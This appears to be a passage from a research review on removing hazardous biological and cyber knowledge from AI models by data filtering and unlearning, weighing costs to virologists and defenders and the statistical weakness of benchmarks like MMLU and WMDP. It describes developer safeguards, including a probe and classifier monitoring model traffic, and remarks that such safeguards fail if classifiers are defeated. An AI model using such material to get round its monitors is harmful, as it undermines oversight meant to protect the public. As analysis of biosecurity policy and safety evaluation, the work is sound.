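Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77% of the total rise in viral loss at 3 billion parameters. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction got worse. Correlation fell by 0.342 across six experiments on retroviruses, compared with 0.018 across nine experiments on the family that includes influenza.

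The explanation seems to be that a model can lose only what it would otherwise have learned. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering generally worsened predictions more for the families that the unfiltered models predicted well. The largest unfiltered model predicted retroviral proteins best, with a loss of 1.05 nats, compared with 1.64 for the next best viral family. ESM-2 is fairly weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, so a better model might lose more, and across more families.

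The choice of test proteins also exaggerates the average rise in viral loss. Retroviruses made up 18% of the viral proteins in the language-modelling test but only about 3% of those the filter removed. At 650 million parameters, the average rise was 0.125 nats. Weighting each group of viruses by its share of the removed data lowers it to at most about 0.07.

Filtering also hurt mutation prediction more in experiments that measured a viral protein's function than in those that measured its stability. Stability depends on how amino acid chains fold, which a model can learn from any protein. How well a protein functions in a particular virus depends more on that virus's evolution.

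### How close to the boundary the damage reaches

Narrow filters caused most of the increase in loss on viral sequences that wide filters did. At 650 million parameters, removing only the virus families that infect humans raised the average loss by 0.102 nats, while the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised it by 0.161. The narrow filters had little effect on the virus families they left in. A developer worried about human pathogens could therefore keep the viruses of bacteria and plants, with little loss to the researchers who study them.

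The widest filter also removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, the experiment's clearest example of a domain adjacent to the viral data. The human genome, for example, contains genes left behind by ancient retroviruses, including one for syncytin, a protein that helps form the placenta. Syncytin is classified as a human protein, but a search for proteins related to viral ones could well flag it.

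Maiwald and colleagues report that non-viral loss under this filter stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's. But the relatives make up only about 4% of non-viral proteins, or roughly 120 of the 3,000 in the test if the sample was representative. If their loss had risen by 0.15 nats and nothing else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.006. Loss on the relatives could therefore have risen about as much as loss on viral proteins did at 650 million parameters, and the average would still be within the reported range. Separate results for the relatives would show whether this happened. It is less of a concern with the narrower filters, because they left the relatives in the training data.

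### ESM3-open

EvolutionaryScale released ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, for non-commercial research. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus-related data, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The filter removed 10.6 million sequences in all. The company also deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords that users could include in a prompt to describe the protein they want, because they related to viruses or toxins.

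The developers trained an unfiltered twin with the same amount of compute, so their comparison measures the effect of the filter fairly directly:

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation effects, 28 viral experiments (rank correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mutation effects, 189 other experiments (rank correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure of viral proteins (accuracy from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

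A correlation of 0.17 is about what a standard table of amino acid substitutions achieves with no information about the particular protein. The drop of 0.11 is close to the drop of 0.124 that Maiwald and colleagues measured in their largest model, although the two teams used different architectures and filters. The developers of ESM3-open also found that their model was very slightly worse at predicting the structures of standard test proteins.

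Excluding viral data weakened predictions of viral protein structure much less than predictions of viral mutation effects, probably because all proteins fold according to the same physics. A virologist who wants the rough shape of a protein would therefore lose less than one who wants to know how mutations would affect it.

The ESM3-open filter also removed non-viral proteins. Its lists included 147,000 sequences from organisms such as dangerous bacteria, and it removed proteins similar to those too. An average over 189 experiments would hardly change if the model had become worse at modelling a few bacterial species, so the drop of 0.01 does not rule out a loss for people who study those bacteria.

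### Evo 2

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe models with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, the larger trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The researchers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data but kept those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked.

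Evo 2 did well on the organisms that remained in its training data. It was competitive with leading protein models of a comparable type at predicting the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins, and it outperformed earlier models on RNA that does not code for proteins. A classifier built on its internal activity gave the best results to date on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Keeping phages in the data was also useful because researchers later used Evo models to design complete phage genomes, and phages can treat bacterial infections.

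These results show that a model trained without eukaryotic viruses can be very useful, but they do not measure how much the exclusion reduced its performance. Brixi and colleagues compare Evo 2 with other models, but not with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, which would have been extremely expensive to train at this scale. An unfiltered Evo 2 might have been slightly better on human genes, or no better at all. The ESM-2 results make a large difference seem unlikely, though they come from much smaller models trained on proteins.

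### Who bears the loss

Every experiment in this section counts worse performance on viral proteins as success, but that same result is a loss for people who fight viruses. According to *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses*, models that predict mutation effects improve viral surveillance and let researchers design vaccines and treatments ahead of time. The paper covers 40 pathogens that the World Health Organization considers pandemic threats, many of which receive little surveillance. Prediction may be especially useful for these poorly monitored pathogens, because researchers have fewer observed strains to learn from.

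Structure prediction also helps people find treatments. Gladstone Institutes' *3D Shapes of Viral Proteins Point to Previously Unknown Roles* describes how a team led by the biochemist Jennifer Doudna predicted the shapes of nearly 70,000 viral proteins and matched them to proteins with known functions. The team found that phages and viruses of higher organisms share a way of evading immune systems. Evo 2's developers trained it on the genomes of phages but not on those of viruses that infect higher organisms, so its users would have a harder time finding such connections.

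Gene therapy shows that taxonomy can be a poor guide to hazard. Many treatments use adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease, to carry DNA into a patient's cells. The virus infects humans, so a filter based on host removes it along with dangerous viruses. Other treatments use vectors derived from HIV, which belongs to the family on which performance fell most in the ESM-2 experiment. Evo 2's rule also excludes the viruses of crops and livestock, which matter to agricultural researchers.

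A gap in one model's training data can carry over to models built from it. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, developers built 253 of 1,196 recent biological models by fine-tuning an existing one, most often a member of the ESM-2 family. The database it describes includes tools for designing vaccines and viral vectors. If ESM-2 had been trained without viral proteins, developers fine-tuning it for such tools would have had to find and add that data themselves.

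Virologists have substitutes for some tasks. EVMutation, an older statistical method, fits a separate model to the known relatives of each protein. In tests by the developers of ESM3-open, it predicted viral mutations better than even the unfiltered version of their model. EVMutation needs a good collection of related sequences, but *Sequence-Based Protein Models for the Prediction of Mutations Across Priority Viruses* found enough sequence or structural information to model most of the 40 pathogens effectively. The practical loss in mutation prediction may therefore be smaller than the fall in correlation suggests. Substitutes for designing new proteins seem harder to find, and nobody appears to have measured how much filtering slows a real vaccine or gene-therapy project.

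### Support and objections

Supporters of these exclusions emphasise how little else the models lost. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, credits the Evo and ESM teams with greatly reducing performance on dangerous tasks while preserving desirable capabilities. It concludes that the vast majority of biological data can stay open. The evidence supports the claim about preserved capabilities for proteins and genomes outside the excluded groups. But predicting viral mutations is both a dangerous and a desirable capability, so a vaccine designer could reasonably dispute that claim.

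Direct objections to removing viral data are harder to find. In a response to the US standards agency NIST, Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, called data "the lifeblood of AI model training" and said the shortage of large, curated datasets makes it harder to build better models. This is a general argument for sharing data and does not address whether viral sequences should be an exception.

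*Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) found that existing models for predicting which proteins interact fail especially badly on viral proteins, partly because they lack varied data. Malicious actors could exploit these blind spots, and well-meaning researchers could overlook a hazard. The tests did not compare filtered models with unfiltered ones, but removing viral data would presumably make such gaps worse. A model trained on little viral data is less useful for both designing dangerous proteins and recognising them.

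A developer can instead restrict what users do with a model. In May 2026, the research organisation Biohub released the weights of a newer protein model, ESMC. Biohub's free online platform restricts keywords and sequences matching controlled pathogens and toxins, according to the model card, *ESMC 6B* (Biohub, 2026). This should burden users less than removing all viruses from the training data, because someone designing a harmless viral vector can still use the platform. The restrictions do not apply to people who download the weights.

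### Why text may behave differently

The small loss on non-viral proteins depends partly on how sequence databases are organised. Each record contains one protein from one source, so deleting a viral record removes no other data. But web pages often cover several subjects, and the document filters that EleutherAI used also removed papers on hepatitis and organ transplants.

Protein models also seem to gain little from viral proteins when predicting non-viral ones. Viral records made up less than 1% of the ESM-2 training data, and many viral proteins have no close relatives outside viruses. By contrast, written explanations of viruses probably also teach a language model ideas used in the rest of biology, such as cell receptors and gene expression.

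The ESM-2 filters removed whole groups of viruses, whether or not a particular protein was dangerous. A text filter that did the same would remove introductory virology, vaccine research and most public health advice on infections, which few developers would accept. They want to remove only hazardous virology, but no database labels paragraphs as hazardous or safe. The protein experiments are good evidence that a model can lose a well-separated subject without losing much else, but they did not test the harder task of removing only part of virology.

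## What the tests can and cannot detect

Most of the small losses reported in the language-model experiments are averages over MMLU. When a paper finds no significant drop in a subject close to the hazardous one, the test often had only a few hundred questions. Many of the tests would miss losses large enough to matter to a biologist, and flawed questions distort estimates of both how much hazardous knowledge was removed and how much other capability was lost.

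### Question counts and statistical power

A score is an estimate, because another set of equally good questions would have given a slightly different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

standard error of the score = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Someone who knows only the scores of two models, A and B, has to combine both uncertainties:

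standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

By the usual 5% rule, a gap is significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error.

A paired comparison, which compares the two models' answers question by question, is more sensitive because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of the gap between two scores is usually about the same as the standard error of one score.

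The table applies these rules to MMLU, using question counts from *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) and assuming 45% accuracy, roughly what EleutherAI's models scored overall. The last column is the true loss that a paired comparison would detect in 80% of experiments.

| Subjects | Questions | Standard error | Smallest significant gap, unpaired | Smallest significant gap, paired | Loss found 80% of the time, paired |
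|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| School and college biology | 454 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Virology | 166 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| Computer security | 100 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 13.9 |

On the school and college biology tests, a gap of up to about six points between two models could be due to chance. A true loss of 6.5 points would not be statistically significant in about half of unpaired comparisons.

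In a worked example, Miller finds that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point gap 80% of the time, assuming fairly precise scores on each question. If answers are marked only right or wrong, Wang's rule of thumb implies about 2,200 questions, nearly five times as many as MMLU has on school and college biology.

Comparing models question by question should help most with unlearning, because the models before and after it differ by only a few hundred training steps and give the same answer to most questions. Suppose that, on a test of 454 biology questions, unlearning changes 4% of the answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. The net loss of three points is less than one standard error when calculated from the two scores alone. In a paired comparison, the standard error is only about one point, so the loss is clearly significant. This calculation requires the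 number of answers that changed in each direction, which a table of before-and-after scores does not include.

### Dilution

The MMLU average can't detect even a complete loss of virology knowledge. A 20-point fall in the virology score lowers the average by 0.24 points, and a fall from 50% to guessing lowers it by 0.3 points. A paired comparison can only detect a difference of at least 0.8 points.

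Some recent work scores the adjacent subjects separately. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 44.7% to 27.7%. Overall MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but accuracy on subjects close to cybersecurity fell by 3.0, from 55.3% to 52.3%. In biology, the same method lowered accuracy by 1.2 points overall and by 1.0 in the adjacent subjects.

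Separate scores avoid the dilution, but each is still based on few questions. The paper's adjacent cybersecurity scores are all consistent with a set of 300 questions. On a set that size, the three-point fall amounts to nine questions, or about one standard error, so it could be a real loss or chance.

Scoring every subject separately also produces false alarms. With 57 subjects and a 5% threshold, about three will appear to change by chance. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistical software package, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by naming, before they see any results, the few subjects close to the removed knowledge that they care about.

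### Chance in training

These error bars account only for chance in the choice of questions. The 1.7-point MMLU drop under EleutherAI's strong filter is larger than the 1.2 points in the table, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it, but chance differences between training runs still could.

Wang points out that the reverse mistake is also common. Some researchers repeat a run on the same questions with several random seeds and treat the spread in scores as the whole uncertainty, which leaves out the noise from the choice of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. If that applied to MMLU, the true standard error would be between 0.7 and 1 point instead of 0.4.

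### Errors in the virology questions

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each MMLU subject. They estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but they found errors in 57% of the virology sample. About a third of the virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. More than 20% of the college chemistry questions also had errors, which matters for filters aimed at chemical weapons.

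Errors in the virology questions hide part of the loss of adjacent knowledge. GPT-4o scored 60% on the full virology sample and 91% on the questions without errors. If such a model lost all its virology knowledge and had to guess, its score would fall by 66 points on the questions without errors but by only 35, about half as much, on the full sample.

Before unlearning with RMU, Yi-34B scored 57% on virology, about the same as the strongest models in Gema and colleagues' comparison. It probably knew most of the introductory material, so its 35-point fall may understate what it lost. Researchers could use only the sound questions, but about 70 would remain if the sample is representative.

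### Shortcuts in WMDP

EleutherAI found that a person who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. It also gave three open models the answer options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing.

EleutherAI's robust version removes those 405 questions, leaving 868. EleutherAI's cloze version has the 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of answer options.

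Shortcuts make removal look less complete than it is. If a model's score on the original test falls from 75% to 46%, the usual correction for guessing implies that it kept 42% of its knowledge. But it may have kept none and be choosing answers by their length. EleutherAI's strongly and weakly filtered models still scored 49% and 57% on the shortcut questions. The shortcuts also changed which filter looked better. The strong filter seemed to have removed slightly more knowledge when measured on the full test, but the weak filter did when measured on the robust questions.

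A very low score can also mean that unlearning damaged more than the model's hazardous knowledge. RMU lowered Zephyr's score on the full test to 31%, well below what the longest-answer rule achieves. A model that had lost only the facts should still be able to use clues like answer length. RMU probably also disrupted Zephyr's ability to read and compare the options, and the benchmark counts that damage as successful removal.

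If MMLU's biology questions contain similar clues, a model can also answer some of them correctly without knowing biology. The drop in its score would then understate how much other biology it lost along with the hazardous knowledge.

### Questions that the removal texts never covered

Unlearning researchers usually take the texts to be forgotten from a collection that comes with WMDP, then test the model with WMDP's questions. In cybersecurity, the texts and questions match poorly. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched these texts for the longer words from each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

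Many of the matches are coincidences. One question is about a malicious script that downloads a file, and the matching text only has the word "downloads" in the web address of some router software. Hu and colleagues inspected five cybersecurity matches and judged one to be genuine. They estimate that the texts teach 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are too few to support that estimate, since the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a third of the questions. They did not inspect the biology matches in this way, so 92.9% is probably too high as well.

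A method that removed exactly what the texts contain would therefore barely lower the WMDP-Cyber score, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had failed. Hu and colleagues' method lowered the score by only three to five points. RMU lowered it close to chance, so it must have disrupted much knowledge that the texts don't contain. An experiment that requires a score near 25% will tend to overstate how much capability a model loses through narrow removal, because only broad disruption can lower the score that far.

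Some of the questions also test legitimate skills. One asks for the output of a short C program that repeatedly shifts and combines numbers. A model that can no longer answer it has lost some ability to follow code, but WMDP counts that loss as removal of hazardous knowledge rather than as damage. This calls for caution about the evidence that RMU separated cybersecurity from neighbouring subjects more easily than it separated virology, since that evidence relies on WMDP-Cyber to measure how much hazardous knowledge RMU removed.

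### Harmless questions in a hazardous context

Exams present each question alone, but people often ask harmless questions in the middle of a conversation about something sensitive. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by putting a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and marking only the answer to the second. The figures are percentages for Zephyr-7B, averaged over ten runs. RMU-LAT adds latent adversarial training to RMU, and RA² is the method the paper proposes.

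| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU alone | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

RMU lowered MMLU scores by 1.6 points when the questions were asked alone and by 26 points when a hazardous question came first. In one example, Ling and colleagues asked an RMU model which pigment makes plants green. It answered correctly, but it produced gibberish when a preface to the question mentioned biosecurity.

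RA² moves the model's activity on hazardous text towards nearby activity from ordinary text rather than a meaningless point. This halved the damage but left a loss of nearly 14 points. The damage also depends on how much hazardous material the prompt contains. When a short hazardous cue replaced the full WMDP question, RMU's accuracy was only about three points below the original model's.

An exam question about pathogens followed by one about law is an artificial prompt, but a biosafety officer's conversation with a model would contain similar material. Plain MMLU would not detect the problem. Filtering should not cause it, because a model that never learned the subject has no disrupted activity for the context to trigger.

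RMU reduced Zephyr's general capabilities only slightly, but it lowered the newer Qwen3-8B's plain MMLU accuracy from 72.9% to 57.3%.

### Written answers and code

Choosing a letter on a multiple-choice test requires much less ability than writing an explanation. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on both multiple-choice and written answers. It measured what the models kept using multiple-choice tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (which checks whether a model follows instructions). NPO and similar methods looked about as good as RMU on the multiple-choice tests but did substantially worse on the written ones. The multiple-choice comparison somewhat overstates NPO's performance, since NPO scores 46% on MMLU elsewhere in the paper, against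 60% for RMU.

Multiple-choice tests may not show differences in how unlearned models fail. When Fan and colleagues asked about a risk of working with RNA viruses, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU chose the same wrong letter, so a multiple-choice test would score them the same. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote an incoherent sentence.

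Ling and colleagues report starker results for the GradDiff method. Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 50.8%, and its score for written answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 34.8 to zero.

Whether an unlearning method appears to have removed any knowledge can depend on the test format. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tested models on WMDP in three formats. RMU lowered success in all three, while NPO lowered it in two and raised it in the third, where the models had to generate text.

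Written answers also let researchers look for damage they did not anticipate. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated comparison of a model's text before and after it unlearned Harry Potter. The comparison found almost no differences on two sets of prompts. On a third set, where the models had to complete passages about particular people and things, the unlearned model was vaguer and made more factual mistakes. The effect was mild, and averaging over all three sets would have made it look even smaller.

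HumanEval, the most familiar coding test, has only 164 programming problems. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* reports that adding its method to an existing one lowered the HumanEval score by 3.7 points, which is only 0.67 standard errors. On a coding test three times as large, the score fell by 0.6 points. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. Averaging many attempts at each problem in a paired comparison reduces this to between 2 and 4 points, so repeated runs can make even a small coding test useful.

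### Laboratory and agent work

Scientists and engineers increasingly use models for tasks with many steps, such as diagnosing a failed experiment or finding a bug in a large program. The main filtering experiments do not measure performance on these tasks. EleutherAI acknowledges that it used only multiple-choice questions about biological hazards and that real capability may also require interpreting images and using tools. It did not train its models to act as assistants or agents. Models of that size, trained that way, would probably fail most agent tasks with or without filtering, so comparing them would reveal little about its effect.

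A harder virology test could help. EleutherAI mentions the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), which includes images. Such a test can detect a loss only in a model that did well on it before removal. Even then, a lower score could mean that the removal worked, that the model became less useful to legitimate virologists, or both.

Small losses can add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and removal lowers the chance of success at each step from 98% to 96%. The chance of finishing falls from 55% to 29%. A two-point loss on an exam could correspond to a loss of about 25 points on a long task. Real agents can notice mistakes, try again and look things up, so the true loss might be much smaller, and measuring it requires testing models directly on long tasks.

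### A more informative test

A non-significant result favours whoever ran the smallest test, because more noise makes a real loss harder to find. Equivalence testing reverses this. Before seeing any results, the developer fixes a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and then claims that the cost is acceptable only if

observed loss + 1.645 × standard error of the gap < margin

If a filter counts as harmless only when the test shows that any loss is within a set margin, a noisy test makes that claim harder to support. Maiwald and colleagues used this approach for their protein models, but it is rare in work on text. With right-or-wrong answers and Wang's rule of thumb, a test needs about 1,700 biology questions to give a truly harmless filter an 80% chance of passing with a three-point margin. With MMLU's 454 questions, the margin would have to be about six points for the same chance.

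Researchers can get a more precise score from the same questions by recording the probability the model assigns to the right answer instead of marking its answer right or wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance by two-thirds, which is equivalent to tripling the number of questions. Researchers should also account for related questions when they calculate the standard error. Miller finds that when many questions concern the same passage, the true standard error can be three times the estimate that treats them as independent. Questions taken from one textbook chapter could have a similar problem.

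The developer should score each adjacent subject separately and publish the model's answers to individual questions, so that others can make paired comparisons. For a filter aimed at biological weapons, the subjects might be virology, immunology, cell biology and medicine, tested through written answers and laboratory problems as well as exams. For a cybersecurity filter, the tests should include writing, debugging and securing code.

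Several training runs are also necessary. If scores typically vary by one point between otherwise identical runs, a comparison of one filtered and one unfiltered model could show a gap of up to 2.8 points by chance. With five runs of each, that falls to 1.2 points. Repeating runs is easy for unlearning, since RMU takes less than two minutes to train on Zephyr, according to Ling and colleagues. For filtering, each run requires training a model from scratch, so a developer might have to measure the variation on smaller models and assume it is similar at full size.

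Two further controls would suit studies of filtering well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used both to measure how techniques for running models more efficiently affect their output. The first is a comparison with no true effect, such as two models trained on the same unfiltered corpus, in which the test should find no loss. The second is a model with a known deficit, such as one trained without any virology. If the test can't detect that deficit, its failure to find a loss in the filtered model is not evidence that the loss is small.

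## What developers report about filtering in released models

Large AI companies could run most of these tests on their own models, since they can afford a second training run and write their own exams. But their published accounts of filtering are much less detailed than the research papers. Some name the subject they filtered, but few report a measured effect, and those that do usually measure the effect on hazardous knowledge rather than on other capabilities.

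| Developer and model | What the developer reduced | Stage | Effect stated with the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Pretraining | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Cyber capabilities | "During its training" | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Nothing removed; no deliberate training on cybersecurity tasks | Not applicable | Scores beside other Claude models |
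| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Cybersecurity data and tasks | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | Exploit test: 90.5% without removal, 81.0% with it |
| Reflection, Beam (November 2026) | Duplicates, sexual content, personal data | Pretraining | None |

These four companies are only part of the industry. Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba may filter more than they do, or less.

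### What "filtering" refers to

OpenAI wrote in the model card for gpt-oss that it had reused the pretraining filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content from GPT-4o, its earlier proprietary model (quoted in Goldman 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, Fortune). The quoted passage does not give the share of text removed or the loss in any other subject. OpenAI also halved several of the biology datasets for gpt-oss, which could well have reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary biology more than the filter did. Separating the two effects would take additional training runs.

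Other companies use the word "filtering" more loosely. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of the company's safety work on Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The filters removed duplicate text, sexual content and personal information. Reflection leaves filters for individual harms to future models, so Beam's safety filtering doesn't appear to have targeted hazardous science.

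Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and Anthropic describes the data for its later Sonnet 5.5 in the same terms. The classification could be a weapons filter like the one Anthropic tested in 2025, or a filter for badly written web pages.

### Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data

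Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found the model got steadily better at exploiting software as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data for mid-training, a phase between pretraining and later training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

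Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run arbitrary code. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

The drop of 9.5 points doubles the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Allowing three attempts also makes the difference look smaller. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the single-attempt success rate would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide.

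Either way, the model kept most of the ability. One likely reason is that both stages come after pretraining, by which point the model had probably trained on a lot of text about computer security. Rathi and Radford found that filtering works far less well when it starts late. The other likely reason is that exploiting a program depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing security text from pretraining as well would help distinguish these explanations.

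The removal's effect on coding is unknown. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% that Moonshot AI lists for Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. The model can evidently still program very well. But the improvement over K3 reflects both the removal and a large amount of extra training, and neither Maier nor AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a coding score for the version without the removal. The removal might have had no effect on the long-project score, or it might have lowered it by a few points.

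The loss to defenders is equally unclear. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that nobody reviews. Some of that work involves showing that a flaw can be exploited. The company's test measures this skill, and the removal made the model worse at it.

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted by AsiaOne, and according to Maier it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. The released model is still strong at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Staying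 a few months behind the frontier requires much less removal than making a model useless to an attacker, so whatever coding ability K3.1 Pro lost is a poor guide to how much a model would lose under the stricter goal.

### Anthropic's attempts to hold back cyber ability

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them relative to its other capabilities. The announcement doesn't describe the method or its effect, but it reports a notable improvement over Opus 4.6 in software engineering, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the model's system card that Opus 4.7 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks and more capable overall.

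A successful reduction would produce that pattern if models that improve at programming normally also improve at hacking. The pattern could equally arise because Anthropic devoted the extra training to other skills. There is no way to tell which explanation is right without a version of Opus 4.7 that was not part of the experiment.

For Opus 5, Anthropic reports a simpler policy, which was not to train the model deliberately on cybersecurity tasks. Its system card compares the result with Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, and with Mythos 5, a stronger model:

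| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: at least a crash | 38.5% of targets | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial progress | 68.8% of trials | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8.8% of trials | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into working attacks. This gap is convenient for defenders, who need to find a flaw to fix it but only sometimes need a working exploit. It also suggests that at least part of offensive skill can lag behind the rest, contrary to the view that cybersecurity is inseparable from programming.

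Opus 5 did, however, produce about six times as many working Firefox exploits as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes its cyber skill to general improvement, so leaving out the specialised training did not stop the ability from growing. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated network attacks and found them about as capable as Mythos 5. The early versions completed one simulation in eight of ten attempts.

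SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the weaker exploit development as deliberate. Omitting cybersecurity training may well have contributed, but the two models differ in other ways too, and a generally stronger model should do better at a long, difficult task like writing an exploit. As with Opus 4.7, the evidence lacks a comparison with a second version of the same model, in this case one trained on cybersecurity tasks.

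Agentic coding was among the areas where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8, so its coding did not visibly get worse. This policy should do little damage anyway, because a developer who leaves out attack exercises can use the same training for other programming tasks. Removing every document about security, by contrast, would also remove explanations of how to write safe code.

### Refusals, classifiers and trusted access

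Anthropic relies mainly on controlling what users can do with a capable model. On Opus 5, a small probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Users can ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic says that attackers more commonly search compiled programs, while customers need to check source code to write secure software.

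Drawing that line by filtering training data would be very hard, because the two tasks use much of the same knowledge. Blocking is also easier to change than filtering. Anthropic blocked both kinds of search on an earlier model, Fable 5, but permitted the first on Opus 5. To undo a data filter, a developer has to put the text back and train the model further.

Security professionals can apply for exemptions for work such as finding bugs or, for enterprise customers, testing whether they can break into a network. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a broader version of this approach. The two products are one model with different safeguards, and the general release blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An approved virologist therefore loses nothing, in principle, which is also the aim of the removable modules that Roland and colleagues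 tested. Unlike removing a module, though, these safeguards leave the knowledge in the weights of both products, so the protection fails if someone steals the weights or defeats the classifiers. When a classifier blocks a student's question, the student is also no better off than if the model had never learned the answer.

Reflection can't use any of this once people have downloaded Beam. It trained the model to refuse instead, and justified the release under its policy, which considers whether a model adds risk beyond that of the open models people can already download. Reflection judged that Beam did not add materially to that risk. A developer who reasons this way has little incentive to be the first to filter, because removing hazardous knowledge from one model would lower the risk only if the other open models lacked it too.

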